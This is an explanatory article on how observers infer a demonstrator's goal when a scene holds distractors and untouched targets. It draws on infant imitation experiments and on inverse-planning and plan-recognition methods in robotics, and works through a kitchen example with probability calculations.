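# Inferring a demonstrator's goal when the scene contains distractors and targets that are never touched

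## What goal inference from a demonstration is

Goal inference from a demonstration is the task of watching someone act and working out what they were trying to achieve. Psychologists study how children and apes do it. Roboticists study it because they want machines to learn household jobs from one or two demonstrations, without a programmer. The observer sees movements and the changes they cause, and has to work out which of those changes the demonstrator intended. The demonstrator may also have wanted some things to stay as they were.

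A kitchen scene, extended from one that Huang, Chao and colleagues (2019) filmed in a mock kitchen for *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, shows the difficulty. A bowl stands on the table, a cracker box blocks the way to the stove, a mug is already on its coaster, and a sugar tin stands to one side. The demonstrator puts the cracker box on a shelf, puts the bowl on the stove, and stops. Her goal was "bowl on stove and mug on coaster". She moved the box only because it was in the way, and she left the mug alone because it was already where she wanted it. The tin was irrelevant.

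| | In the goal | Not in the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Moved** | bowl | cracker box |
| **Not moved** | mug | sugar tin |

An observer can fill in the rows of this table immediately, but she needs the columns, which are hard to infer from the rows.

Action copying, the simplest approach for an observer, means reproducing the demonstrator's behaviour without separately estimating its goal. It gives the right result for the bowl, which goes on the stove, and the tin, which nobody touches. It fails for the box, which the observer will put on a shelf whether or not it is in anyone's way, and for the mug, which the observer will ignore even if it is lying in the sink.

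End-state copying ignores the movements and reproduces the whole final arrangement, whether or not the demonstrator intended every part of it. It therefore includes "mug on coaster", which action copying misses. But it also includes "box on shelf" and "tin to one side", because it has no way to tell which conditions to leave out. If we treat each method as producing a list of conditions to satisfy, action copying lists two, of which one is intended, and misses another intended condition. End-state copying lists four, of which two are intended, and misses none.

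In *Effective Robot Task Learning by Focusing on Task-relevant Objects*, Lee, Lee and colleagues built a system that uses something close to the rule that an object matters if it moves. Cameras film a person handling blocks. Each block has a relevance score that rises while the block is moving and decays while it is still, and the system leaves blocks that score below a threshold out of the task description. They filter objects because a robot that attends to every known object ends up with a "too specific and brittle task description", which is also a good argument against end-state copying. Five volunteers demonstrated each of two tasks five times, and the system recovered the right sequence of actions in 22 of 25 demonstrations of the first task and 16 of 25 of the second.

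The tasks suited the rule, though, because every block people were told to move belonged to the task. In the kitchen, the cracker box would score high and the mug would score zero. The demonstrator can mark an object as relevant, whatever its score, by picking it up and shaking it first. The system would then treat the mug as relevant, but only if the demonstrator realised that her observer needed the help.

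### Terms

A demonstration is recorded or observed behaviour from which an observer is to learn what to achieve. The survey *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of record. One pairs each state with the action the demonstrator took, as when a person guides a robot's arm by hand and the robot logs its joint angles and torques. The other holds only states, which is roughly what someone watching from across the room gets. Written as states, the kitchen demonstration has three entries: the scene at the start, the scene with the box on the shelf, and the scene with the bowl on the stove as well. In all three, the mug is on its coaster and the tin is to one side, so the record shows no difference in how they behave.

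A predicate is a statement about objects that is true or false in a given state, such as on(bowl, stove). Logicians call only "on" the predicate, and call on(bowl, stove) a ground atom, meaning a predicate with particular objects filled in. Huang and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably, and the distinction doesn't affect the kitchen example.

A goal is the set of conditions the demonstrator meant to bring about or keep true. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2022) formally defines a goal as a set of ground atoms, which holds in a state if every atom in the set is true there. The goal in the kitchen is therefore {on(bowl, stove), on(mug, coaster)}.

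Under this definition, many goals can fit the same final state. Take four of the facts that are true when the demonstrator stops: the bowl is on the stove, the mug is on the coaster, the box is on the shelf, and the tin is to one side. Any non-empty selection of these facts could be the goal, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 candidates, and all 15 hold in the final state. Huang and colleagues point out that the goal can remain ambiguous even when the observer also has the sequence of high-level actions. A similar ambiguity affects inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for recovering the reward a demonstrator was maximising. Burnwal and colleagues call inverse reinforcement learning ill-defined because several optimal courses of behaviour can explain one set of demonstrations, and many reward functions can explain one course of behaviour.

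The number of candidate goals also depends on the choice of predicates. *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* gives the example of putting a kettle on a table. The task is usually done once the kettle is on the table, but in some cultures or contexts its exact position and the direction it faces may also matter. An observer whose only predicate is on(kettle, table) cannot represent the stricter goal, so she cannot infer it. If she had very fine predicates, she would have many more candidates to choose between.

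A distractor is an object in the scene that is not part of the goal, whether or not the demonstrator moves it. The cracker box and the sugar tin are both distractors. This definition is deliberately broader than the everyday sense, which suggests an unused object, because a distractor that the demonstrator picks up is more misleading than one she ignores.

An untouched target is an object that is part of the goal but never handled by the demonstrator, because it is already in the desired state at the start. The mug is an example. It is part of the goal in that she would have put it on the coaster if she had found it anywhere else, and would have put it back if she had knocked it off.

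An ambiguity similar to the one with the mug appears in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), where artificial teachers demonstrate arrangements of coloured blocks. At the start, a red block is close to a green one and a blue block lies apart. When the goal is "blue close to red", a naive teacher moves the blue block next to the red. It does the same when the goal is "all three close together", because red and green are already close. A second teacher, which had trained on recovering its own goals from its own demonstrations, moved the red block to the blue one for the first goal and the blue block to the other two for the second. A demonstrator can therefore sometimes remove the ambiguity by acting differently from how she would if nobody were learning from her, but the demonstrator in the kitchen, like the naive teacher, does not do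 this.

### Imitation and emulation

Comparative psychology, the study of behaviour across species, has older terms for part of this. Roughly, imitation is reproducing an act as well as its result, and emulation is reproducing the result by whatever means. In the encyclopedia entry *Imitation*, Heyes (2024) gives the example of someone who sees another person move a potato across a plate with a fork. She can emulate this by moving her own potato and fork until her plate looks the same, without having to copy how the other person holds the fork.

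Definitions of imitation differ on whether the imitator must attend to the demonstrator's goal. Heyes defines imitation in the narrow sense by bodily form. Parts of the observer's body come to move as the corresponding parts of the other person's body moved, which requires no view about what that person wanted. Tomasello (2016), in *Cultural Learning Redux*, would call copying without attention to the goal "mimicking", and he keeps the term "imitative learning" for a learner who attends to both the actions and the goal behind them. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation*, a study of 12-month-olds, sorts most definitions into those based on behaviour and those based on intention. An observer who slavishly repeats both moves in the kitchen is an imitator under a behaviour-based definition but may well not be under an intention-based one.

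Definitions of emulation also differ. For Tomasello, an emulator notices that a jar opens and tries to open it, paying no attention to what the other person did. In *Social learning in humans and other animals*, an emulator actively models the other individual's goal but uses her own means to reach it. *The direct perception hypothesis* describes the role of goal understanding in emulation as controversial, which seems fair.

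For the kitchen example, the most useful distinction is between two kinds of emulation. *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* describes a scheme by Huang and Charman that includes both end-state emulation and goal emulation. In end-state emulation, seeing a result prompts the observer to reproduce it, without reference to how the demonstrator achieved it. In goal emulation, the observer attributes a goal to the demonstrator and finds her own way to achieve it. The two are hard to tell apart when there is one object and one result, but they differ when there are four objects, because only the goal emulator has to decide whether the demonstrator wanted the box on the shelf.

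Lopes, Melo and colleagues, in *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, make the alternatives explicit enough to calculate with. Their simulated observer gives each available action three scores. Q_B reflects its own baseline preferences, such as a liking for less effort. Q_E reflects how well the action reproduces the final state of the demonstration. Q_I reflects how well it serves the demonstrator's inferred intention, which the model finds by a form of inverse planning, that is, by asking which goal would make the observed behaviour a sensible plan. The observer then takes the action with the highest weighted sum:

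Q = λ_B·Q_B + λ_E·Q_E + λ_I·Q_I, with the three weights adding up to 1.

In their smallest example, the world has two states, X and Y, and two actions, A and B, that each lead from X to Y. The demonstrator uses A. The observer prefers B, so Q_B is 0 for A and 1 for B. Both actions reach Y, so Q_E is 1 for each. Q_I is 1 for A and 0 for B, because the demonstrator could have used B but did not, which makes "reach Y by means of A" a more likely intention than "reach Y".

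If the weights are 0.2 for baseline preference, 0.5 for the end state and 0.3 for intention, A scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and B scores 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the observer copies A. If 0.2 of the weight moves from intention to the end state, A still scores 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, but B scores 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, so the observer reaches Y in its own way. The end-state term is the same for both actions, so the choice depends only on whether the intention weight is larger than the baseline weight.

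Lopes and colleagues call an observer with all its weight on Q_E an emulator and one with all its weight on Q_I an imitator. Their emulator copies the end state, since the effect it aims at is always the last state of the demonstration. In the kitchen, it would reproduce the final states of the box and the tin. Only their imitator infers a goal, although that goal may include a particular way of acting. A reader coming from Heyes would expect nearly the reverse, which is a good reason to ask of any claim about "imitation" whether the observer had to infer what the demonstrator wanted.

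### Acting in a different kitchen

If the observer only ever had to act in the same kitchen, with the box blocking the stove and the mug on its coaster, she would not need to infer the goal. She could copy the demonstrator's actions or the end state, and either way she would clear the box and put the bowl on the stove. An observer who had inferred the goal would do the same, except that she might put the box somewhere other than the shelf.

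In a different layout, the bowl is still on the table, but the cracker box is at the far end of the counter, out of the way. The mug is on the draining board and the sugar tin is on the windowsill.

| Observer | What she does | Needless moves | Goal reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action copier | box to shelf, bowl to stove | 1 | no, the mug stays on the draining board |
| End-state copier | box to shelf, bowl to stove, mug to coaster, tin to its old place | 2 | yes |
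| Infers the goal | bowl to stove, mug to coaster | 0 | yes |

The end-state copier's two extra moves are harmless in this kitchen. In a kitchen with no free shelf, however, she cannot meet the condition she has set herself, and she may abandon or delay a job that she could have finished in two moves. If the room contains forty objects, she has to restore forty positions.

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, observe that the same task can call for different action sequences in different scenes, and that the same action sequence can serve different tasks. In the two layouts, for example, the same goal requires moving a box in the old kitchen and a mug in the new one. A demonstrator who likes her crackers put away before she cooks would have made the same two moves, but for her the box on the shelf would be part of the goal. Huang and colleagues conclude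 that the robot should carry over the list of predicates from one kitchen to another. It treats that list as a planning problem in the new room and works out its own actions.

Many robot policies learn something closer to the demonstrator's actions than to the goal. Behaviour cloning, the most direct way of learning from demonstrations, trains a policy to predict the action the demonstrator took in each state. Burnwal and colleagues describe the resulting policy as very fragile because one wrong prediction can take the robot into a state that no demonstration covered, where the policy has no data to guide it.

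*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested this in robot policies that work from images and a written instruction. Models that scored above 90% on the standard LIBERO benchmark fell to 0.0% after changes to the objects, starting states, instructions and surroundings. Some kept making the grasping movement after an irrelevant item had replaced the target, and their output stayed the same when the instruction was gibberish. The result shows that a policy can do very well in familiar layouts while hardly depending on what the task is. It does not show a failure to infer a goal from watching, because these policies were given the goal in words.

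The collapse is not uniform. *RageVLA* (2026) reports that strong models collapse under two of the benchmark's five kinds of change, position and task, and concludes that the models "have learned to replay trajectories". Its own policy receives accurate object positions as input, which give the bowl's location but not whether a cracker box belongs on a shelf. As testers moved objects further from their usual places, that policy degraded far more slowly than π0.5, a competing model tested under the same conditions.

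## How experiments with children separate reading a goal from copying an action

When an infant watches an adult hang a loop on a hook and then hangs it there herself, a psychologist learns little about whether she worked out what the adult wanted, copied his hand movements, or reproduced the arrangement he left behind. All three would put the loop on the hook, just as every observer in the original kitchen would put the bowl on the stove. Experimenters therefore need a demonstration after which the different kinds of observer would act differently. They also need a test that works without language, since most of the children in the studies below were between 12 and 19 months old.

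### Watching someone fail

One way to test whether children read a goal or copy an action is never to show them the result. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, gave forty 18-month-olds five toys that his laboratory had built, so that no child could have seen them before. The toys were a dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull, a loop and a prong, a string of beads and a cylinder, a plastic square with a hole that fitted over a post, and a box with a recessed button that could be pressed with a stick to sound a buzzer.

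Ten children watched an adult succeed with each toy. Another ten watched him try and fail three times, without speaking or showing frustration. His hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the loop fell to the left of the prong, then to the right, then below it. A third group saw him handle the toys for the same length of time without attempting anything, for example by pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. The last group saw no demonstration. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

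After watching the failed attempts, a child who copied the actions would let her hand slip off the dumbbell and drop the loop beside the prong. A child who copied the end state would leave the dumbbell in one piece and the loop on the table, because that is how the demonstration ended. A child who had inferred the goal would pull the dumbbell apart and hang up the loop, although she had never seen anyone do either.

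Children who had seen the adult try and fail completed the act he intended in 40 of 50 trials (80%), compared with 38 of 50 (76%) for those who had seen him succeed. The rates were 24% with no demonstration and 20% after the irrelevant handling. Children who had seen failures took an average of 5.1 seconds to complete the act, not significantly longer than the 4.0 seconds for those who had seen it done, and Meltzoff found no sign of trial and error on the videotapes.

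Meltzoff thinks it unlikely that the children were trying to copy the slip and pulled the dumbbell apart by accident, partly because missing is easier than succeeding. Letting the square slide off the post, for example, takes less skill than fitting it on. Also, when a child's own hands slipped off the dumbbell, she immediately pulled harder and stopped only when it came apart.

The movements alone might also have suggested the result, whether a person or a machine made them. Meltzoff tested this with another sixty 18-month-olds and the dumbbell. Half watched a woman's hand slip off the end, and half watched a mechanical device whose pincers pulled and slipped in much the same way. Both groups watched closely, but 60% of the children who saw the woman pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who saw the device. In the earlier experiment, 20% of the children had pulled it apart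 with no demonstration at all, so the children do not seem to have learned anything about the toy from watching the device.

Meltzoff leaves open how much the children attributed to the adult. They may have thought he had an intention in his mind, or only that his action was directed at a result. Either would count as inferring a goal in the sense that matters for the kitchen.

### What the toys themselves suggest

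Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, proposed an explanation that does not require infants to infer the adult's goal. It relies on affordances, the uses that an object offers, as a hook offers a place to hang things. When the adult fails to hang the loop, he still brings it right up to the prong. An infant who sees this may notice that the loop fits over the prong and hang it up without inferring what he wanted.

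They rebuilt Meltzoff's toys and added two conditions. In one, the infant saw the toy in its starting state, then a cardboard screen, then the finished result, but never saw anyone handle the toy. With the buzzer, the infant only heard the result. In the other condition, the experimenter held the two parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds, once, and put them back. Forty infants averaging 19 months of age took part in the first experiment and forty averaging 17 months in the second, with ten in each condition. The table gives the share of trials in which the infants produced the target act, both at any point in the 20 seconds and as their first action.

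| What the infant saw | 19 months, within 20 s | 19 months, first action | 17 months, within 20 s | 17 months, first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstration | 76% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| Start and end states only | 48% | 26% | 39% | 16% |
| Parts held close together | – | – | 48% | 28% |
| Irrelevant handling | 25% | 12% | – | – |

Within the 20 seconds, infants who had seen failed attempts did not do significantly better than infants who had seen only the start and end states, or the parts held close together. The first actions are a bigger problem for Meltzoff, because most infants began by doing something other than what the adult was trying to do, which is odd if they knew the adult's goal. Huang, Heyes and Charman suggest that the infants were exploring the toys and discovering what the parts could do.

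I would not go as far as treating Meltzoff's result as explained away.

The infants in the screen group had seen the end state, while those who watched failed attempts had to infer it, so similar rates don't imply that both groups worked out what to do in the same way. The comparison is also weak because each group had only ten infants. At 19 months, the 48% for start and end states also did not differ reliably from the 25% for irrelevant handling, whereas the 54% for failed attempts did. The demonstration in which an adult holds the parts together is a better test, because it doesn't show the end state. But the second experiment had no irrelevant-handling group as a baseline, and an adult who holds a loop a centimetre from a prong for ten seconds may well look as if he is about to hang it up.

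Meltzoff's machine provides the best evidence against the affordance account because its pincers moved the toy much as the hands did. But he used it only with the dumbbell, which starts in one piece, so the argument about bringing two parts together didn't apply. A machine that kept dropping a loop beside a prong would be a more informative comparison.

A replication by Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999), described by Huang, Heyes and Charman, gives Meltzoff some further support. The 18-month-olds who saw failed attempts completed the act in 72% of trials. Those who saw only the end state did so less often, but they had not seen the starting state. The 12-month-olds seldom completed the act after seeing failed attempts.

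### The principle of rational action

In Meltzoff's experiment, infants had to infer a result they had not seen. Another experiment showed infants the result and varied the demonstrator's reason for the method used to reach it. This second experiment relies on the principle of rational action, the assumption that an agent will reach its goal by the most efficient means its situation allows. Under this assumption, an observer who knows any two of the action, the goal and the constraints can infer something about the third.

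*Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001) describes earlier evidence that infants use this principle. Infants watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over an obstacle to reach a larger one. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it took the straight path, although the straight path was the new movement. Longer looking usually indicates surprise, and the jump was no longer needed to reach the larger circle. Infants of 6 months did not show the effect.

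The principle seemed to conflict with another of Meltzoff's findings. In 1988 he had shown 14-month-olds an adult who lit up a box by touching it with her forehead. A week later, 67% of the infants did the same, even though using a hand would have been much easier.

Gergely and colleagues suspected that the infants had noticed the adult's free hands. If she could have used her hands but used her head instead, an observer who assumes she is efficient should conclude that using the head has some advantage. Lopes's simulated observer reasons in a similar way when the demonstrator uses action A even though action B was available. But if the adult's hands are busy, that explains why she used her head, and an infant whose own hands are free has no reason to copy the head action.

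In one experiment, an adult said she was cold and put a blanket round her shoulders before lighting a lamp with her forehead. Thirteen infants saw her do this with her hands visibly free, and the other 14 saw her do it while holding the blanket closed with both hands. The infants came back a week later and had 20 seconds with the lamp.

| | Adult's hands free | Adult's hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
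| Action copier | head | head |
| End-state copier | hand | hand |
| Observer who assumes efficiency | head | hand |
| Infants who used their heads | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |

Gergely and colleagues report rates of 75% and 27%, but the figures in the table follow from counts given elsewhere in their paper and reproduce their chi-square statistic of 6.238.

Every infant touched the lamp with a hand at least once, and 9 of the 12 who used their heads had already lit it by hand, which fits the prediction less well. Those 9 cannot have needed the head touch to turn on the light. Gergely and colleagues suggest that these infants were trying to find out what they could do with their heads, or were showing the adult that they remembered what she had done.

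### Objections to the lamp study

Paulus and colleagues (2011) proposed that infants copy an action when seeing it activates a similar action they can already perform. An infant needs to support herself with her hands to lean forward and touch a lamp with her forehead. An adult with free hands can rest them on the table and lean in the same way, but an adult clutching a blanket leans in a way the infant cannot match. The infants would then copy the adult with the blanket less often, without any thought about efficiency.

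Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, summarise a version of this account that requires the infant's posture to resemble the adult's and the action to have a visible effect. They argue that other explanations also fit the results of Paulus and colleagues, which limits what we can conclude from those results about how imitation develops.

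A third possibility is that the blanket distracts the infants. *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* first reproduced the original pattern, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. When the experimenters familiarised infants with the unusual situation beforehand, 11 of 15 copied her even though her hands were still occupied. This is a problem for the efficiency account, because the adult had the same reason as before to use her head. It is also a problem for the motor account if her posture was the same. When the experimenters added a distraction while her hands were free, 8 of 15 infants copied her. That is a lower proportion than 10 of 14, but the groups are too small for the difference to be conclusive.

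In the occupied-hands group, 6 of the 11 infants who did not copy the head touch pointed at the adult, often smiling or giggling. Gergely and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the infants remembered what she had done. They may be right, but an infant who remembered only that the woman in the blanket was funny could also have pointed.

Not every study has found this pattern. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* reports that 10 of 20 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were covered, and 4 of 10 when they were visible. The difference was not significant, and it was the opposite of what the efficiency account predicts. The second group was small, but the result is still evidence against a large and dependable effect.

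A related experiment avoids the problem of posture. In *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006), an adult used a particular action to make a toy animal reach an endpoint. The adult could have used a more straightforward route in one condition, but a barrier blocked it in the other. The infants copied the action more when the adult had chosen it freely. Since the adult moved a toy in both conditions, the infants' ability to balance cannot explain the difference. The barrier might have distracted the infants, as a blanket might, so the result is stronger evidence against the objection about posture than the one about distraction.

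Together, these experiments make it reasonable to think that infants sometimes use an adult's constraints to interpret her actions, though the lamp study alone is not strong evidence for this.

### When the action is the goal

An observer who infers goals should sometimes attend to how an action is done, because the manner can itself be the goal. Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005), in *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, tested this with a toy mouse. An adult made the mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. In one condition the mouse ended up in a toy house, and in the other it ended up at the same place on the mat with no house there.

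An observer who copies actions would make the mouse hop in both conditions, while one who copies end states would put it down in the final position in both. An observer who infers the goal would treat the conditions differently, because the adult probably wanted the mouse in the house if there is one and probably wanted it to hop if there isn't.

At both ages, the infants usually just put the mouse in the house when there was one, and copied the hopping and the sounds when there was not. They could evidently copy the movements, so lack of skill does not explain why they usually left them out when there was a house. A sceptic could still argue that seeing a house prompts infants to put things in it and distracts them from the hopping, which is the affordance objection again.

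The result also suggests that an observer in the kitchen could misread the demonstrator's goal. If she assumes that the demonstrator wanted an object to be where it clearly ended up, she will conclude that the cracker box belongs on the shelf. To avoid this, she has to consider what the first move made possible for the second.

Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra, in *Sensitivity to communicative relevance tells young children what to imitate*, conclude that children also decide what to copy based on its relevance to what the adult is communicating. They showed 18-month-olds a toy animal hopping or sliding into a house, and varied how relevant the style of movement was to what the adult was communicating. If a child already knows that the animal is going into the house, for example, the hop may be the only new thing the adult has to show her.

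### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children sometimes copy steps that visibly achieve nothing, which psychologists call overimitation. In the best-known demonstration, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a stick. Some steps were useless, such as poking the stick into a hole in the top, because a barrier separated that hole from the reward. When the box was opaque, both groups copied these steps. When the box was transparent and the barrier visible, the chimpanzees tended to skip the useless steps, but the children still tended to copy them.

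Several explanations of the children's behavior differ on whether it involved a goal at all, although at first sight the children were copying actions and the chimpanzees were inferring a goal.

The children may have thought that the steps did something they could not see. An adult who pokes a stick into a hole on purpose, when she could have gone straight to the reward, presumably has a reason. Gergely and colleagues attribute the same inference to infants who see an adult use her head when her hands are free. The inference leads to a false belief about the box, but it assumes that the demonstrator is efficient.

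Children may also copy for social reasons. In *Young children use imitation communicatively*, children often smiled, made eye contact or used showing gestures while they imitated, which suggests that they were partly trying to communicate with the other person. A child who copies a useless step to connect with an adult may not have inferred anything about the adult's goal.

Bifocal stance theory separates instrumental actions, which serve a material goal, from ritual-like ones, which serve a social goal. A child who sees an action as part of a ritual will copy it faithfully, because how a ritual is performed matters. *If you presume relevance you don’t need a bifocal lens* argues that this strict division is unnecessary. It proposes that children assume that what a knowledgeable person communicates to them is relevant, and that this one assumption can explain why they copy some actions exactly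 and adapt others.

The evidence on how children respond to being addressed supports this last account better for younger children than for older ones. According to *Why Do Child-Directed Interactions Support Imitative Learning in Young Children?*, children between 15 and 18 months are more likely to copy an action faithfully if the adult engages with them directly. By the age of two, they copy aloof adults just as faithfully, and four-year-olds copy equally well whether someone teaches them, demonstrates to a third person or acts alone. If older children copy because they think someone is communicating with them, they must think so even when there is very little sign of it.

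In several of these explanations, the child copies the useless step because of what she thinks the demonstrator is trying to do or to teach. She may think the goal is to get the reward out in that particular way. The chimpanzees' behaviour is also ambiguous, because a chimpanzee that leaves out the useless step may have understood the demonstrator's goal and found a shorter way to reach it, or may simply have learned where the food was.

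## Scoring candidate goals against observed behaviour

Inverse planning quantifies the kind of reasoning that Gergely and colleagues attribute to the infants in the lamp study. For each goal the demonstrator might have had, the observer works out what a sensible person would do to achieve it, then gives that goal a probability based on how well this matches what the demonstrator did.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) that an observer has a model of how goals produce actions and inverts it to infer goals from actions. They compare this with vision, which has to recover a scene from an image, the reverse of computer graphics, which produces an image from a scene. Their *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) developed the method in detail and tested it against people's judgements.

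### From goals to plans and back

Suppose the demonstrator in the kitchen has picked up the bowl and started walking round the left side of a counter. The observer thinks she is taking it to either the stove or the sink. Inverse planning then has four steps.

1. List the candidate goals, here "bowl on stove" and "bowl in sink", and give each a prior, which is its probability before the demonstrator does anything.
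2. Find out what each goal would lead a sensible person to do. A robot can use a planner for this, a program that takes a starting state and a goal and finds actions that lead from one to the other.
3. Work out how probable the observed behaviour is under each goal. This probability is the goal's likelihood.
4. Combine the priors and likelihoods using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

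The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies each goal's likelihood by its prior, then divides by the total so the results add up to 1.

The third step needs an assumption about how closely people stick to the best plan. If the observer assumed that they always do, one wasted step could rule out the true goal. The noisy-rational choice rule is more forgiving:

P(plan | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

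Plans can be compared by their number of steps, the time they take or the effort they need. The number β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the plan that needs the least. Suppose one route to the stove takes 5 steps and another takes 7. At β = 0 she ignores the difference and takes either route with probability 0.5. At β = 1 the shorter route is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the longer one, so the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. At β = 2 she takes the shorter route with probability 0.98.

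Baker and colleagues apply the same kind of rule to each action in turn instead of to whole plans. They point out that choosing β involves a compromise. A high value is a very good fit for someone who takes the shortest path but a very bad fit for a wanderer, whereas a low value fits most behaviour moderately well but none of it closely.

### Do people judge goals this way?

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a circle moving through a simple maze with three marked destinations, A, B and C, and told them that the circle was an alien heading for one of these. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers picked the most likely destination and rated the others relative to it. The 99 animations varied the alien's path, the position of C, and whether a wall in the middle of the maze had a gap in it.

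The most informative comparison was between a solid wall and a wall with a gap. When the wall was solid, an alien going round it could have been heading for A or B, and viewers gave the two similar probabilities until it had passed the wall and turned towards one of them. When a gap offered a shortcut to B, viewers who saw the same path gave B a much lower probability early on. An alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap. An observer who attended only to movements could not have made this distinction, because the movements were identical.

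Baker and colleagues compared several versions of inverse planning with these ratings. The alien had a single fixed goal in one version, could change its goal along the way in another, and could visit a subgoal first in a third. They also tested a simple rule that picks whatever the alien moved towards in its latest move. The version with changing goals fitted best in this experiment, with β = 2 and a probability of 0.25 that the goal changed after each action.

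This is good evidence that people weigh an agent's path against the alternatives open to it. We learn less from the experiment about the first step of the method, because the viewers already knew that the alien was heading for A, B or C, whereas someone watching a cook isn't given a list of possible goals.

### With and without the observed actions

In the maze, the computer could work out the best action from every square. That is impractical in a scene with many objects, because the number of possible arrangements grows so quickly. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) instead used planners that search for a good plan without first evaluating every state. The original version of the method kept a candidate goal only if an optimal plan for that goal included the observed actions, so it could reject the true goal, or every goal, when the demonstrator was slightly inefficient.

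They removed this limitation the following year. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, call the planner twice for each goal. The first call finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in the order they occurred, and the second finds the cheapest plan that does not. If we call their costs c_with and c_without, the likelihood is

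P(observed actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (c_with − c_without)))

For each candidate goal, the noisy-rational rule is applied to just two plans, the easiest one that includes the observed actions and the easiest one that avoids them. The goal gets a high likelihood if avoiding those actions would have made it harder to reach, and a low one if the actions took the demonstrator out of her way.

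Suppose the cheapest way to get the bowl to the stove costs 5 with the observed steps and 7 without them. For the sink, the costs are 8 with them and 5 without. With β = 1, the likelihoods are

stove: 1 / (1 + exp(5 − 7)) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

sink: 1 / (1 + exp(8 − 5)) = 1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.05

If the two goals have equal priors, the probability that the goal is the stove is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95. The behaviour is about 18.6 times more probable under the stove goal than under the sink goal (the likelihood ratio, computed from the unrounded likelihoods). A strong prior can offset much of even this strong evidence. If this demonstrator takes bowls to the sink nine times out of ten, the probability of the stove falls to about 0.67.

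Comparing the two plans also lets the observer distinguish goals that the original version treated alike. Ramírez and Geffner describe an agent on a grid that can move only horizontally or vertically. The possible goals are directly above it, above and to the left, and above and to the right. The agent first moves up, which is part of a shortest plan for all three goals, so the original version keeps them all. But avoiding the upward first move lengthens the plan only for the goal directly above, because stepping sideways and back adds two moves. With equal priors and β = 1, that goal gets a probability of about 0.47 and the others about 0.27 each.

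The formula can also handle a demonstrator who takes an inefficient route. In another example, an agent on a grid with six possible goals follows a path that doesn't fit an optimal plan for any of them. The original version would rule out all six, but the newer one ranks them and, by the eleventh step, gives nearly all the probability to the goal the agent eventually reaches.

Considering only two plans can make the likelihood inaccurate. Suppose a goal has four plans tied for the lowest cost, and the observed actions appear in one of them. A demonstrator choosing at random among the four would take that plan a quarter of the time, but the formula gives a likelihood of one half. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this and argue that the approximation is reasonable when the best plan with the actions and the best plan without them are each unique or differ in cost.

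The tests covered six kinds of problem, including one in which an agent stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With a planner that finds optimal plans, the true word was always among the top-ranked candidates, although an average of six words tied for first when the observer saw only 10% of the actions. With a much faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found, the true word was never among the top-ranked candidates at 10%, and was among them only 73% of the time when the observer saw every action. The observer's own planning therefore limits how accurate the inference can be. If she misses an easy way to reach the sink, she will misjudge what it means that the demonstrator didn't take it.

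The kitchen problems were easier in one respect, because there were only three candidate goals: making breakfast, lunch or dinner. The observer saw which objects a person took and which appliances they used. With the optimal planner, the true meal was always among the top-ranked candidates once the observer saw at least half of the sampled actions. But even when the observer saw all of them, an average of 1.47 meals ranked first, because some demonstrations do not contain enough information to identify a single meal.

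### Ways of writing a goal down

An observer can only infer a goal that she can represent. Four forms of representation are common, and they differ in how they handle the box, the tin and the mug from the original kitchen.

| Form of the goal | Cracker box and sugar tin (distractors) | Mug (untouched target) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete final state | cannot leave them out | includes the mug's position |
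| List of predicates | can leave them out | can include on(mug, coaster) |
| Reward function | can give them no weight | can reward having the mug on its coaster |
| Program | need not mention them | can include a rule such as "every mug on a coaster" |

A complete final state has the same weakness as end-state copying because it includes the position of every object. A designer can avoid this by describing the state with fewer variables, such as only the bowl's position, but then she has decided in advance which objects matter.

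Ramírez and Geffner represent goals as lists of predicates. In their delivery problems, a goal sets destinations for some or all of six packages, and any package it leaves out can end up anywhere. Such a list specifies what must be true at the end but not how the demonstrator should get there, so it couldn't represent hopping as the goal in Carpenter's mouse demonstration.

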